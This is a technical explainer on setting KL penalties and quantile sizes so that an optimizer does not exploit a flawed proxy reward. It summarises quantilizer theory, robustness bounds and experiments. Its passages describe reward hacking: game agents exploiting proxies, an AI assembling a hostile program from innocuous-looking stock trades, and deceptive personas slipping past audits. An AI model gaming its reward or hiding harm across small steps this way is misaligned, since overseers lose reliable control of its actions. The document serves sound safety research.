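# Setting a KL Penalty or Quantile Size from the Distance Between a Proxy and the True Objective

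## What a KL penalty or a quantile assumes about the proxy's error

Designers often cannot measure what they want from an automated system (the true objective), so they give it a score to maximize instead (the proxy). For instance, researchers fine-tune a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons between answers. On ordinary answers, the reward model's scores mostly match human judgments. But a system that searches hard for high scores drifts toward answers where the two differ, and past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when it is used as a target.

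One common defence keeps the system close to behavior that its designers already find acceptable. Let π₀, the base distribution, be the distribution of ordinary actions: what a person would do in the system's place, say, or what the language model would have answered before fine-tuning. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its own actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀ is the average log ratio of their probabilities, taken under π:

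KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[ln(π/π₀)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. An agent under a KL penalty maximizes its average proxy score minus β times the divergence, so the KL coefficient β is the amount of proxy score subtracted per nat. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular way to regularize fine-tuning on human feedback, used in most implementations as of 2026.

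A quantile rule instead restrains the agent by making it choose at random from the top-ranked actions. A q-quantilizer ranks ordinary actions by the proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015). Few people have tried to build a quantilizer, and GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a forum index page, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

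The choice of β or q determines how closely the agent stays to π₀. If the restraint is too loose, the agent optimizes the proxy at the expense of the true objective (Goodhart's law), and if it is too tight, the agent does little better than π₀. The loosest safe setting depends on how wrong the proxy can be, and a simple game makes that dependence exact.

### The game

Write U for the proxy, V for the true objective and e = U − V for the error, which is positive where the proxy overrates an action. The designers know U but not V. Suppose that an adversary sees the agent's policy and then picks V from a set of candidates around U. This is the ambiguity set, and the number that fixes its size is its radius. The agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst case:

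max over π of [ min over V in the set of E_π[V] ]

Because V = U − e, the adversary makes E_π[e], the average error on the actions the agent takes, as large as the set allows. That largest value depends only on π, so the agent maximizes its proxy score minus a penalty equal to the largest average error its policy could face. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that in sequential decision problems, policy regularization is equivalent to robustness to uncertainty about the reward, and each uncertainty set has its own penalty.

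The game gives a lower bound on the agent's performance that holds even if no real adversary exists, as long as the true objective V is in the set. If V is outside the set, the bound doesn't apply, so it matters which errors each restraint's set includes.

As a running example, suppose the proxy scores of actions drawn from π₀ follow a standard normal distribution, so every quantity is in standard deviations of the proxy. The average action scores 0, one in ten scores above 1.28, and about three in 100,000 score above 4.

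### The quantile's set: a small average error

Assume that the proxy overrates ordinary actions by at most k on average, so that E_π₀[e] ≤ k with e never negative. (Underestimates would change nothing, since an adversary has no reason to make an action better than it scores.) To find the worst loss, rewrite an average under π as a weighted average under π₀:

E_π[e] = E_π₀[(π/π₀)·e] ≤ k · max(π/π₀)

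The adversary reaches this bound by putting all the error on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor over the base distribution. An action with a base probability of one in a million can have an error of a million times k while the average error under the base distribution stays at k. For a given k, the agent's worst-case expected error therefore depends only on its largest probability ratio.

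Given a cap on that ratio, the best policy gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next one, until the probability runs out. With a cap of 1/q, this fills exactly the top fraction q, which makes the agent a q-quantilizer. According to MIRI's announcement, a 0.1-quantilizer incurs at most 10 times the expected cost of π₀, a 0.01-quantilizer incurs at most 100 times, and no other strategy that respects the same limit does better.

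In the running example, the top tenth of actions has an average score of 1.75. If k is 0.05, the worst loss is ten times k, or 0.5, so the floor is 1.25. Ten percent is close to the best choice for this k, since the floor peaks at about 1.26, where it equals the cutoff score. Every action the quantilizer can take has the ratio 1/q, so its KL divergence, the average log ratio, is ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats at 10% and 4.6 nats at 1%.

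### The KL penalty's set: a small exponential average

The policy that maximizes E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) has a well-known closed form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

π ∝ π₀ · exp(U/β)

With a KL penalty of coefficient β, each rise of β in the proxy score multiplies an action's weight by about 2.7. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, this shifts the distribution up by 1/β without changing its width, and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). At β = 0.466 the divergence is 2.3 nats, the same as for the 10% quantilizer, but the penalty gives a higher average proxy score, 2.15 against 1.75.

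The tilted policy's probability ratio, however, grows exponentially with the score and has no upper bound. An adversary who may choose any error that averages 0.05 under π₀ can put all of it on actions that score above 4. π₀ almost never takes these actions, so the error on them can reach about 1,600 standard deviations. The tilted policy takes them 3% of the time and loses about 50 standard deviations on average. Raising the cutoff increases this loss without limit. A small average error under π₀ is therefore not enough to justify a KL penalty.

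What does justify one is an inequality that mathematicians call the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for every policy and every β above zero:

E_π[e] ≤ β·KL(π‖π₀) + β·ln E_π₀[exp(e/β)]

The proof is short; *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning teams of language models, gives it with 1/η in place of β. Tilt π₀ toward the errors to get a distribution π_e ∝ π₀·exp(e/β). Expanding the logarithms gives

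KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_e) + E_π[e]/β − ln E_π₀[exp(e/β)]

Since KL(π‖π_e) cannot be negative, dropping it and rearranging gives the inequality, with equality when π = π_e. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls this result a "change of measure".

The second term on the right contains the assumption about the proxy. Like k, it is an average over ordinary actions, but the average is exponential, so an error of 10β weighs about 22,000 times as much as no error. If E_π₀[exp(e/β)] is at most 1, the term is zero or less and the loss cannot exceed β·KL. The errors that meet this condition make up the KL penalty's ambiguity set. On a region with base probability p, this set allows an overestimate of at most β·ln(1/p), while the quantile's set allows up to k/p. For scores above 4 in the running example, the limit is 4.8 standard deviations with the KL penalty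 and 1,600 with the quantile.

The table compares the two policies for each of the two sets, at k = 0.05 and β = 0.466. The last two columns give the lower bound on the true objective.

| Policy | Average proxy score | KL from π₀ | Largest ratio π/π₀ | Floor, quantile's set | Floor, KL penalty's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantilizer | 1.75 | 2.3 nats | 10 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| KL-penalized policy | 2.15 | 2.3 nats | no limit | none | 1.07 |

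Each policy does better than the other against the adversary it is designed for. The quantilizer has a lower bound on its performance against both adversaries, but the KL-penalized policy has none if the proxy can be wildly wrong on very rare actions.

### Where the robust reading comes from

Researchers did not originally add such penalties as insurance against bad rewards. They mostly wanted agents to keep exploring, and a bonus for randomness (entropy) served that purpose. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with a convex penalty is also optimal for an ordinary, unpenalized problem in which an adversary has altered the rewards and paid for altering them. For the entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform π₀, the adversary's payment grows exponentially with each cut in reward, measured in units of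 the coefficient. (They write ε where β stands here.)

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set of altered rewards for a general base distribution and other divergences. For a KL penalty, the result is the exponential condition above. In the notation used here, where β is the inverse of the paper's, the worst error for each action is β·ln(π/π₀), and the policy is guaranteed to achieve at least E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) for every V in the set.

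In the running example, the worst-case error equals the score minus 1.07, so the true objective is 1.07 for every action and the proxy carries no information about it. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. For a single choice, it makes the theorem of Husain and colleagues rather trivial, because every policy is optimal when all actions have the same true value.

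It also changes what the floor means. An adversary in the KL penalty's set has to offset overestimates in one place with underestimates in another. In a small grid world that Brekelmans and colleagues built, where an agent earned 5 points for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water, the adversary cut the reward for moving toward the goal and raised it for moving toward the water. In the running example, the adversary makes ordinary actions worth 1.07, although they score 0 on average, so a floor of 1.07 is no gain over π₀. If the designers know instead that the proxy is right on average under π₀, they have to subtract the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the floor. For a proxy of pure noise that term is also 1.07, and the floor falls to zero. The quantile's floor avoids this problem because its set contains only overestimates, so ordinary actions can't be worth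 more than they score.

### A price per nat, or a cap on nats

Designers can use KL divergence to restrain an agent in two ways. The penalty form subtracts β from the proxy reward for each nat of divergence from π₀, with no cap on the divergence. In the constraint form, the agent maximizes the proxy subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ τ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two forms produce the same policies. (They write λ for the KL coefficient and use β for a parameter of human choice.) A policy that is optimal for some KL coefficient is also optimal under a cap equal to its own divergence from π₀, and a policy that is optimal under a cap is optimal for some KL coefficient.

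The penalty coefficient β that matches a given KL cap depends on the proxy. In the running example, a cap of τ nats corresponds to β = 1/√(2τ). Rescaling the proxy so that its scores have a standard deviation of 2, while leaving β at 0.466, increases the agent's KL divergence from 2.3 to 9.2 nats. A cap of 2.3 nats would have kept it at 2.3. Because β is measured in proxy points per nat, a reader can't infer the distance from a coefficient of 0.1 in a training recipe without knowing how widely the proxy's scores vary.

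Choosing β rules out very few proxy errors, so β does not act as a radius for the ambiguity set, even though doubling it doubles every error the set allows. Any error with a finite exponential average fits into the set once we subtract the right constant from it, and this changes no decision because it only shifts the true objective by a constant. Even pure noise fits this way, as in the flat-objective example. β sets how much proxy score the agent must gain to justify another nat of KL divergence. The other term, β·ln E_π₀[exp(e/β)], measures the size of the error, and the designers have to estimate it separately before they can choose β well.

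The quantile's k, by contrast, is a radius that excludes any error whose average exceeds k. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also uses a radius, δ. For each prompt, it considers every set of average rewards within distance δ of the learned ones. Choosing a larger δ means trusting the reward model less.

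### Who pays for the KL divergence

Economists used KL divergence to guard against wrong models well before anyone fine-tuned a language model, but their numbers don't carry over directly to a KL penalty on a policy, because their penalty applies to something else. In Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a decision maker has baseline probabilities over models of the world and doubts them. An adversary replaces these with worse probabilities and incurs a penalty of ξ (ξ₁ in the paper) for each nat of distortion. The adversary's best reply multiplies the baseline probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(−utility/ξ), which shifts probability toward bad outcomes. The penalty can also be replaced by a cap on the distortion, with ξ as the cap's multiplier. In both forms, the decision maker is not penalized for unusual behavior.

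In fine-tuning, the agent is penalized for changing its own policy, and the adversary in that game changes rewards, not probabilities. The two formulas have the same form with opposite signs, and a high penalty has opposite effects. At β = 4.66, the agent in the running example is very cautious and moves only 0.21 standard deviations above π₀. A decision maker whose utility follows the same bell curve, facing an adversary with ξ = 4.66, has almost no doubts about the baseline and plans for outcomes only 0.21 standard deviations below it. If both penalties are cut to 0.466, the agent becomes bold, while the decision maker plans for outcomes 2.15 standard deviations below the baseline.

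Hahami and colleagues use both penalties in one system. The reward for each answer is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². An adversary tilts the reward distribution downward and is penalized per nat, while the agent is penalized for leaving π₀. If the reward is normally distributed, the tilt subtracts σ²/(2ξ) from the mean, where ξ is the adversary's penalty coefficient. They warn that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide", but set them equal for simplicity, noting that one could be a multiple of the other. Raising the shared coefficient from 0.466 to 4.66 holds the policy closer to π₀, but it also shrinks the deduction for an answer with σ = 0.5 from 0.27 to 0.03.

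## Setting the quantile from the proxy's average error

The bound k/q on a quantilizer's worst loss holds at every q, so it does not determine which q to use. In a forum post that GreaterWrong dates to January 2016, Taylor showed that the best policy against this adversary is a q-quantilizer for some q. Taylor did not give the value of q there, but q can be derived in a few lines from k and the distribution of proxy scores.

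### From k to q

Let t be the cut-off, the lowest proxy score that the quantilizer accepts. The guarantee is the average accepted score minus the worst loss:

guarantee = E_π₀[U | U ≥ t] − k/q

Putting both terms over q turns this into a kind of average: the accepted scores, added up with their base probabilities, minus k, all divided by q. Like any average, it rises when the designers add something above it and falls when they add something below it. Widening q slightly adds actions that score t, which helps if t is above the guarantee and hurts if t is below it. At the best q, the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

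E_π₀[(U − t)₊] = k

where (U − t)₊ is the amount by which a score exceeds the cut-off, or zero for scores below it. To use the rule, the designers lower the cut-off from the highest score until the average excess, taken over all ordinary actions, has grown to k. The fraction of actions above that point is q, and the cut-off is itself the guaranteed true value.

In the running example, the average excess is φ(t) − t·q, where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. Solving for several values of k gives the following settings.

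| k | Best q | Average proxy score | Worst loss, k/q | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1.73 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.33 | 1.23 | −0.90 |

Taylor's game also lets the agent do nothing and get a value of zero, and the agent acts only if the quantilizer's guarantee is positive. In this example, it stops acting once k reaches about 0.4.

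Underestimating k lowers the guarantee much more than overestimating it does. Suppose the designers believe that k is 0.01 and choose q = 2.6%, but k is really 0.1. The average proxy score is still 2.3, but the worst loss is now 3.8, so the guarantee is about −1.5. That is 2.4 standard deviations below the 0.9 that the right q would have given. If they believe that k is 0.1 and it is really 0.01, they choose q = 18% and get a guarantee of 1.4 instead of 1.9, which is half a standard deviation lower.

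Tom Everitt and colleagues derived a similar rule in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves among a finite number of states with rewards between 0 and 1, and it sees a false reward in some corrupt states. (They use q for the number of corrupt states.) Suppose that at most a share s of the states is corrupt and that, for every threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states show a reward of δ or more. An agent that settles in a random state above the threshold then earns an average true reward of at least δ·(1 − s/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √s, so the agent should draw from the top √s of the states. With 0.1% of states corrupt, it draws from the top 3.2% and is guaranteed an average of at least 0.94. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule above also gives a square root, q = √(2k). With k = 0.001, the agent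 draws from the top 4.5% and is guaranteed an average of at least 0.96. The figures differ because Everitt and colleagues assume that every accepted state shows only the threshold reward.

They also tried their formula on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which they compared with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2 over 100 runs each. With four goal tiles, the derived threshold led to the most true reward, 0.77 against 0.67 for 0.5 and 0.74 for 0.2, though its lead over 0.2 is within sampling error. With two goal tiles, 0.5 did best. With one, 0.2 did best, with 0.38 against 0.05 for the derived threshold. In every grid, all three thresholds did better than an ordinary reward-maximizing agent, which stayed on the corrupt tile and earned 0.03 or less.

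The experiment can't show whether the formula picks the right threshold. Empty tiles showed 0.1 and every other tile showed at least 0.9, so an agent that followed the definition exactly would accept the same tiles at all three thresholds. The differences in results presumably come from how the agent explored the grid or estimated its rewards.

### Where k could come from

Since k is an average over ordinary actions, designers can measure it directly with an audit. They draw actions from π₀, have people judge their true value, and compare the judgments with the proxy. But the errors that matter most may be too rare to appear in the sample.

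*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two appear 49% of the time each, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has the lowest true value, 0.4, but the highest proxy score, 0.64, so an agent that maximizes the proxy always gives the worst answer.

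The rule for q works well in this case if the designers know k. Only the rare answer is overrated, by 0.24, which makes k 0.0048. The best q is then 51%, which includes the rare answer and the best one, and the guarantee is 0.61. This agent gives the best answer 96% of the time and has an average true value of 0.88, against 0.74 for π₀. But an auditor who checks 20 answers has a two-in-three chance of never seeing the rare one. An auditor who misses it finds no overestimates and sets k to zero, and the rule then makes the agent a maximizer.

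More generally, if a failure has probability p under π₀, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. An audit of n actions that finds no failure is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Suppose the designers of the bell-curve example audit 1,000 actions, measure an average overestimate of 0.01 and see no disasters. A disaster with a loss of 30 standard deviations could still happen three times in a thousand, which would add 0.09 to k and bring it to 0.1. The best q then rises from 2.6% to 18%, and the guarantee falls from 1.9 to 0.9. If the loss is 300 standard deviations, k could be 0.91 and the best q is 78%, which is hardly different from imitating π₀. Keeping the unseen part of k to 0.01 takes 9,000 audited actions with no disaster for the smaller loss and 90,000 for the larger one. The number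 required is proportional to the loss from the worst failure the designers can imagine, and an audit that finds no disaster doesn't show how large that loss could be.

The factor 1/q remains even if we audit the quantilizer's own actions. Of 1,000 actions drawn from π₀, about 26 fall in the top 2.6%, and the quantilizer could have taken only those. If all 26 are clean, its failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, which is 0.3% divided by q.

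*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses records of a safe policy's actions to set the cap on π/π₀ directly, without estimating k. (The paper writes β for the cap, which corresponds to 1/q here.) The designers first choose the average loss they will tolerate. The method then estimates the new policy's loss by weighting each recorded loss by how much more or less often the new policy would take that action than the safe policy. The search starts at the safe end and loosens the cap only as long as every cap tried so far meets the tolerance, with a margin for the next, unseen loss. Picking the loosest cap with an acceptable estimate would instead favor caps whose estimates were low by luck.

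This can permit a looser cap than k/q because it uses information about where the losses fell, while k/q assumes they all fell in the worst possible place. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, but only if the loss has a known maximum. A yes-or-no loss has a natural maximum, as in Prinster and colleagues' example of whether a lab can make a proposed protein. A maximum is much harder to name when the loss is everything the proxy leaves out.

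Another difficulty comes up when π₀ is a trained model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, discusses a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to do the task. To quantilize, the designers draw about 1/q answers and keep the top one, which is best-of-n sampling and only approximates a quantilizer. The model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good or, more rarely, as a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. A smaller q makes the agent more likely to pick such outputs if they score well. All of them count toward k, so the designers have to audit the model's own outputs, because a clean record of human behavior would not include these cases. A small q also takes a lot of compute. A 1% quantilizer needs about 100 answers for each one it gives, and according to the post, this probably could not compete with using a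 larger model.

### When the proxy also misses good things

So far k has counted only overestimates. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lets the proxy err in both directions. Carey calls V − U the implicit reward, the part of what the designers want that the proxy leaves out. Assume that it averages at least −k under π₀ and never exceeds some ceiling b on any action. (Carey writes c for the ceiling.) The q-quantilizer's guarantee becomes

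E[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)·b

This equals the old guarantee with k replaced by k + b, and then b added to the result. The designers can therefore use the same rule for q with k + b on the right-hand side, and the guaranteed value is the cut-off plus b.

The extra term is needed because underestimates can offset overestimates in the average. The adversary can make most actions slightly better than their proxy scores and one action enormously worse, while the average error stays at k. The quantilizer multiplies that action's probability by 1/q and loses the hidden benefits of all the actions it discards. In the bell-curve example with k = 0.05, allowing underestimates of up to 0.05 moves the best q from 10% to 18% and lowers the guarantee from 1.26 to 0.95. Allowing underestimates of up to one standard deviation moves the best q to 83% and lowers the guarantee to 0.04, compared with −0.05 for imitating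 π₀.

Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no ceiling, every policy other than π₀ can lose without limit, so only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the implicit reward has a floor but no ceiling, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximizing the proxy outright, and no quantile in between does better. The limit has to be on each action's hidden benefit. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mistakenly put it on the hidden cost, which can be arbitrarily large for any one action provided its average under π₀ stays at k.

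It is doubtful that real tasks have such a limit. Taylor worried about ordinary actions whose large good and bad side effects roughly cancel out. A quantilizer might keep most of the expected harm of such actions and lose the expected benefit. MIRI also listed this among the situations where quantilizers behave poorly.

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, each with a flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated body should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning its ankle forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score. The true objective is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

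The base distributions came from human play. Carey recorded 901 games of Mountain Car and took 380 games of Video Pinball from a public dataset. The paper gives a total of 3,835 games for Hopper, but the two players' shares, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735. Carey built each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the top fraction q of these games, ranked by the proxy. The methods text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, while the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since the discussion of the results refers to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Either way, Carey chose the values from a grid and did not derive them from a measured k.

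The agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three games and got less true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer did much better than a network that imitated all the human games, and the larger quantiles did about as well as that network. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitation network, despite the abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

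Video Pinball should have been the favorable case, because its hidden reward can only be negative, so the guarantee applies. Carey suggests that practice may fall short of the theory because the agent has only samples from π₀ and the network only approximates the quantilizer. Sample size may also matter. One percent of 380 games is about four, which is very little for a network to learn from. In Hopper, where the small quantile worked, one percent is about 38.

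### Many choices in a row

The bound k/q applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of many choices separately, the probability ratios multiply. Taylor illustrated this in September 2015 with two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. With q = 12.5%, an agent that quantilizes both games together picks among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1. If all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers are that high, quantilizing separately gives 64 times the expected cost of π₀, while quantilizing together gives 8 times.

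The separate quantilizer also has a higher average total, 1.88 against 1.67, so a designer who watches only the proxy would prefer it. To bring its ratio back to 8, the designer would have to set q to 35% in each game, which lowers its average total to 1.65. The limit on each choice quickly gets stricter as the sequence gets longer. An agent that drops the worst tenth of its options in each of 100 rounds can reach a ratio of 38,000 over the whole sequence. To stay within a ratio of 10, it can drop only the worst 2.3% in each round.

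The bound is much better if the hidden cost of the sequence is the sum of separate costs for each choice. Then the expected total is at most 1/q times that of π₀, however long the sequence is. Taylor warned against assuming this too readily. In her example, an AI buys or sells one share of stock each minute, and another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1. After a million decisions, that computer runs the resulting file as a program, so the AI could spell out the source code of a hostile AI. Each of its actions would be one that π₀ takes half the time, so a designer who added up costs step by step would wrongly conclude that its expected cost is at most twice that of π₀.

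Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* index dates to April 2018, extends the quantilizer to sequences of choices. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action moves the agent from one state to another with known probabilities. Kosoy assigns the hidden cost to states and assumes that it averages at most k (η in the paper) over the states a reference policy visits, with later visits counting for less. The agent maximizes its average proxy reward minus k times the largest ratio, across states, of its own visit frequency to the reference policy's.

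This is the single-choice problem with visits to states in place of actions, except that the agent can't freely choose how often it visits each state. To reach one state it may have to pass through others, so the best policy is generally no longer a draw from a top fraction. Kosoy proved that, with ordinary exponential discounting, the best policy needs no memory of past states, and gave an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. The stock-trading example fits this framework only if the state includes the recorded file. Random trading then almost never reaches the state in which the file holds the hostile program, so the ratio for an agent that steers toward that state is extremely large, and the penalty rules this out.

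### Deriving q from a generalization bound

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (January 2023), Jeremy Gillen proposed using learning theory to set q. Gillen was dissatisfied with the usual method, which sets q from a limit on expected cost, because "we don't know how much cost is too much". Machine-learning researchers already have methods for computing a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new data of the kind it was trained on.

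Gillen's agent has a learned probability distribution over utility functions instead of a single proxy score. For each policy, this distribution gives a density for every possible true value between 0 and 1. The model's error at a policy is the negative logarithm of the density it gives to the true value, so the error is large when that density is low. The generalization bound limits the average error under π₀ to a number B. Subtracting the lowest possible error from both the error and B keeps the error from going negative. (The post adds this constant, but it has to be subtracted.) The quantilizer argument then applies, and the average shifted error under the agent's policy is at most 1/q times the shifted bound. The agent picks the policy with the highest average value under the worst utility function that meets this limit. A tighter generalization bound lets it optimize harder.

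In Gillen's toy examples, the resulting policy sometimes cuts off the very top of the ranking as well as the lower part, because the value estimates at the top are too noisy to trust, so it is not always a quantilizer. Gillen acknowledges that Taylor had already proved a similar result with a simpler assumption, a limit k on the average distance between proxy and truth. Under that assumption, the best policy is always a quantilizer, and k determines q.

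The proposal adds a source for the error bound, but such bounds tend to be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of 16% on the error of a handwriting classifier whose true error was about 1.8%, and used bounds more than ten times the real error in the toy examples. In the bell-curve example, designers who can only prove that k is at most 0.1 when it is really 0.01 have to promise about one standard deviation less.

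Gillen's simpler suggestion is to measure the error on held-out data and add a margin from a concentration inequality, a theorem that bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The common versions apply only when the error has a maximum, and a negative log density has none. If the model gives almost no density to the truth on one policy in 100,000, a held-out sample of 1,000 will probably miss such policies, just as an audit would.

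One commenter pointed out that a plan made of individually likely steps can be very unlikely as a whole, which is Taylor's problem with repeated games. Gillen's answer is to define the policy distribution over whole plans and then draw the steps one at a time, each conditional on the ones before. The commenter replied that such exact decompositions may be rare. Another commenter expected that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, since each small increase does little damage, and would notice too late that they had crossed a threshold. Gillen thought that a q derived from theory would be harder to tamper with than one set by hand, but conceded that people will still be tempted to bypass the method because it limits capability.

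## Setting the KL coefficient from the spread and tails of the proxy's error

The quantile rule requires only the proxy's average error k, but setting a KL penalty requires the exponential average E_π₀[exp(e/β)]. Designers can calculate this average if they know how widely the errors spread and how quickly larger errors become rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if large errors don't become rare fast enough, a KL penalty guarantees nothing, however small the divergence from π₀.

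### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose that under π₀ the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The adversary can't change this distribution but can choose which actions get the large errors. For normal errors, the term β·ln E_π₀[exp(e/β)] equals σ²/(2β), so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality becomes

E_π[e] ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β)

where KL is short for KL(π‖π₀). Since this holds for every β, the designers can pick the one that gives the lowest bound. That is β = σ/√(2·KL), where the two terms are equal, and the bound is then

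E_π[e] ≤ σ√(2·KL)

With σ = 0.5, a policy 2 nats from π₀ has a worst average error of 1.0, and β is 0.25. At 10 nats, it is about 2.2 and β is about 0.11. The bound is the best possible for normal errors. *How biased is your model?* (2017) proves that, among all distributions within a given KL divergence of a baseline, those that tilt the baseline exponentially reach the largest average.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for errors that aren't exactly normal, as long as they are sub-Gaussian, meaning their exponential averages are no larger than a normal distribution's. (Mroueh writes the KL coefficient as 1/β.) He also applies the bound to the reward itself, which explains why experimenters have found that reward rises with the square root of the divergence. He shows that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling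 from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This limit is 2 nats for about 19 answers and 10 nats for about 60,000.

Now suppose that the proxy's scores are normal too, with standard deviation s. The KL-penalized policy gains s√(2·KL) in proxy score, the most any policy can gain at that divergence. In the worst case the error rises in step with the score, and the gain in the true objective is

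(s − σ)√(2·KL)

If σ is larger than s, any optimization can do harm, and the designers should stay at π₀. σ can exceed s only if high-error actions tend to have low true value, since an independent error always has a smaller spread than the proxy. If σ is smaller than s, the guaranteed gain keeps growing with the KL divergence. With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is 1.0 at 2 nats, 2.2 at 10 nats and 7.1 at 100 nats. The designers can therefore compare σ with s to decide whether to optimize the proxy, but not how far.

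The formula β = σ/√(2·KL) doesn't determine β either, because it takes the divergence as given. Suppose the designers of this agent expect a divergence of 2 nats and set β to 0.25. The agent then moves 8 nats away, because the β needed to hold it at 2 nats depends on the proxy's spread and is 0.5 here. If they recalculate β for 8 nats, they get 0.125, and the agent moves 32 nats away.

In practice, designers would stop because they no longer trust the bell curve. At 10 nats, the agent's typical answer scores about 4.5 standard deviations above the average of π₀, and only about one in 260,000 answers from π₀ scores that high. The best of 1,000 audited answers typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Beyond about 5 nats, the agent's typical answer scores higher than that, so the guarantee depends on errors that nobody has observed.

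### Heavier tails

Large errors are often more common than a bell curve predicts. Mroueh also covers sub-gamma quantities, whose tails can fall as slowly as an exponential curve, so that each additional c of error makes an error about 2.7 times rarer. The exponential average is then finite only if β is larger than c, and the worst average error is σ√(2·KL) + c·KL. The new term grows faster than the proxy's gain, so the floor on the true gain has a peak, at

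KL = (s − σ)²/(2c²)

With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, the floor peaks at 12.5 nats if c = 0.1 and at 0.5 nats if c = 0.5. Its peak values are 1.25 and 0.25, and the KL coefficients that hold the agent at these divergences are 0.2 and 1.0. So c determines the best divergence, but it describes the rarest errors, which are the hardest to measure, and a fivefold mistake in c changes that divergence by a factor of 25.

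A heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law or the lognormal, has a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The exponential average of a heavy-tailed error is infinite for every β, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no bound. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case no inequality could bound the mean using the KL divergence alone. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original.

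The proof constructs this policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is now the desired gain, while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of t. The average rises by at least about c, since the new policy scores more than t in a fraction c/t of cases. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

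For example, suppose the chance of an error above x under π₀ is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that takes actions with such errors 1% of the time raises the average error by 15, and its KL divergence from π₀ is 0.15 nats. A policy that takes actions with errors above a million once in 100,000 actions also raises the average by 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the error instead has a standard normal distribution, the KL divergence needed for the same increase grows with the threshold. Raising the average by 1 takes 5 nats with errors above 10 and 50 nats with errors above 100.

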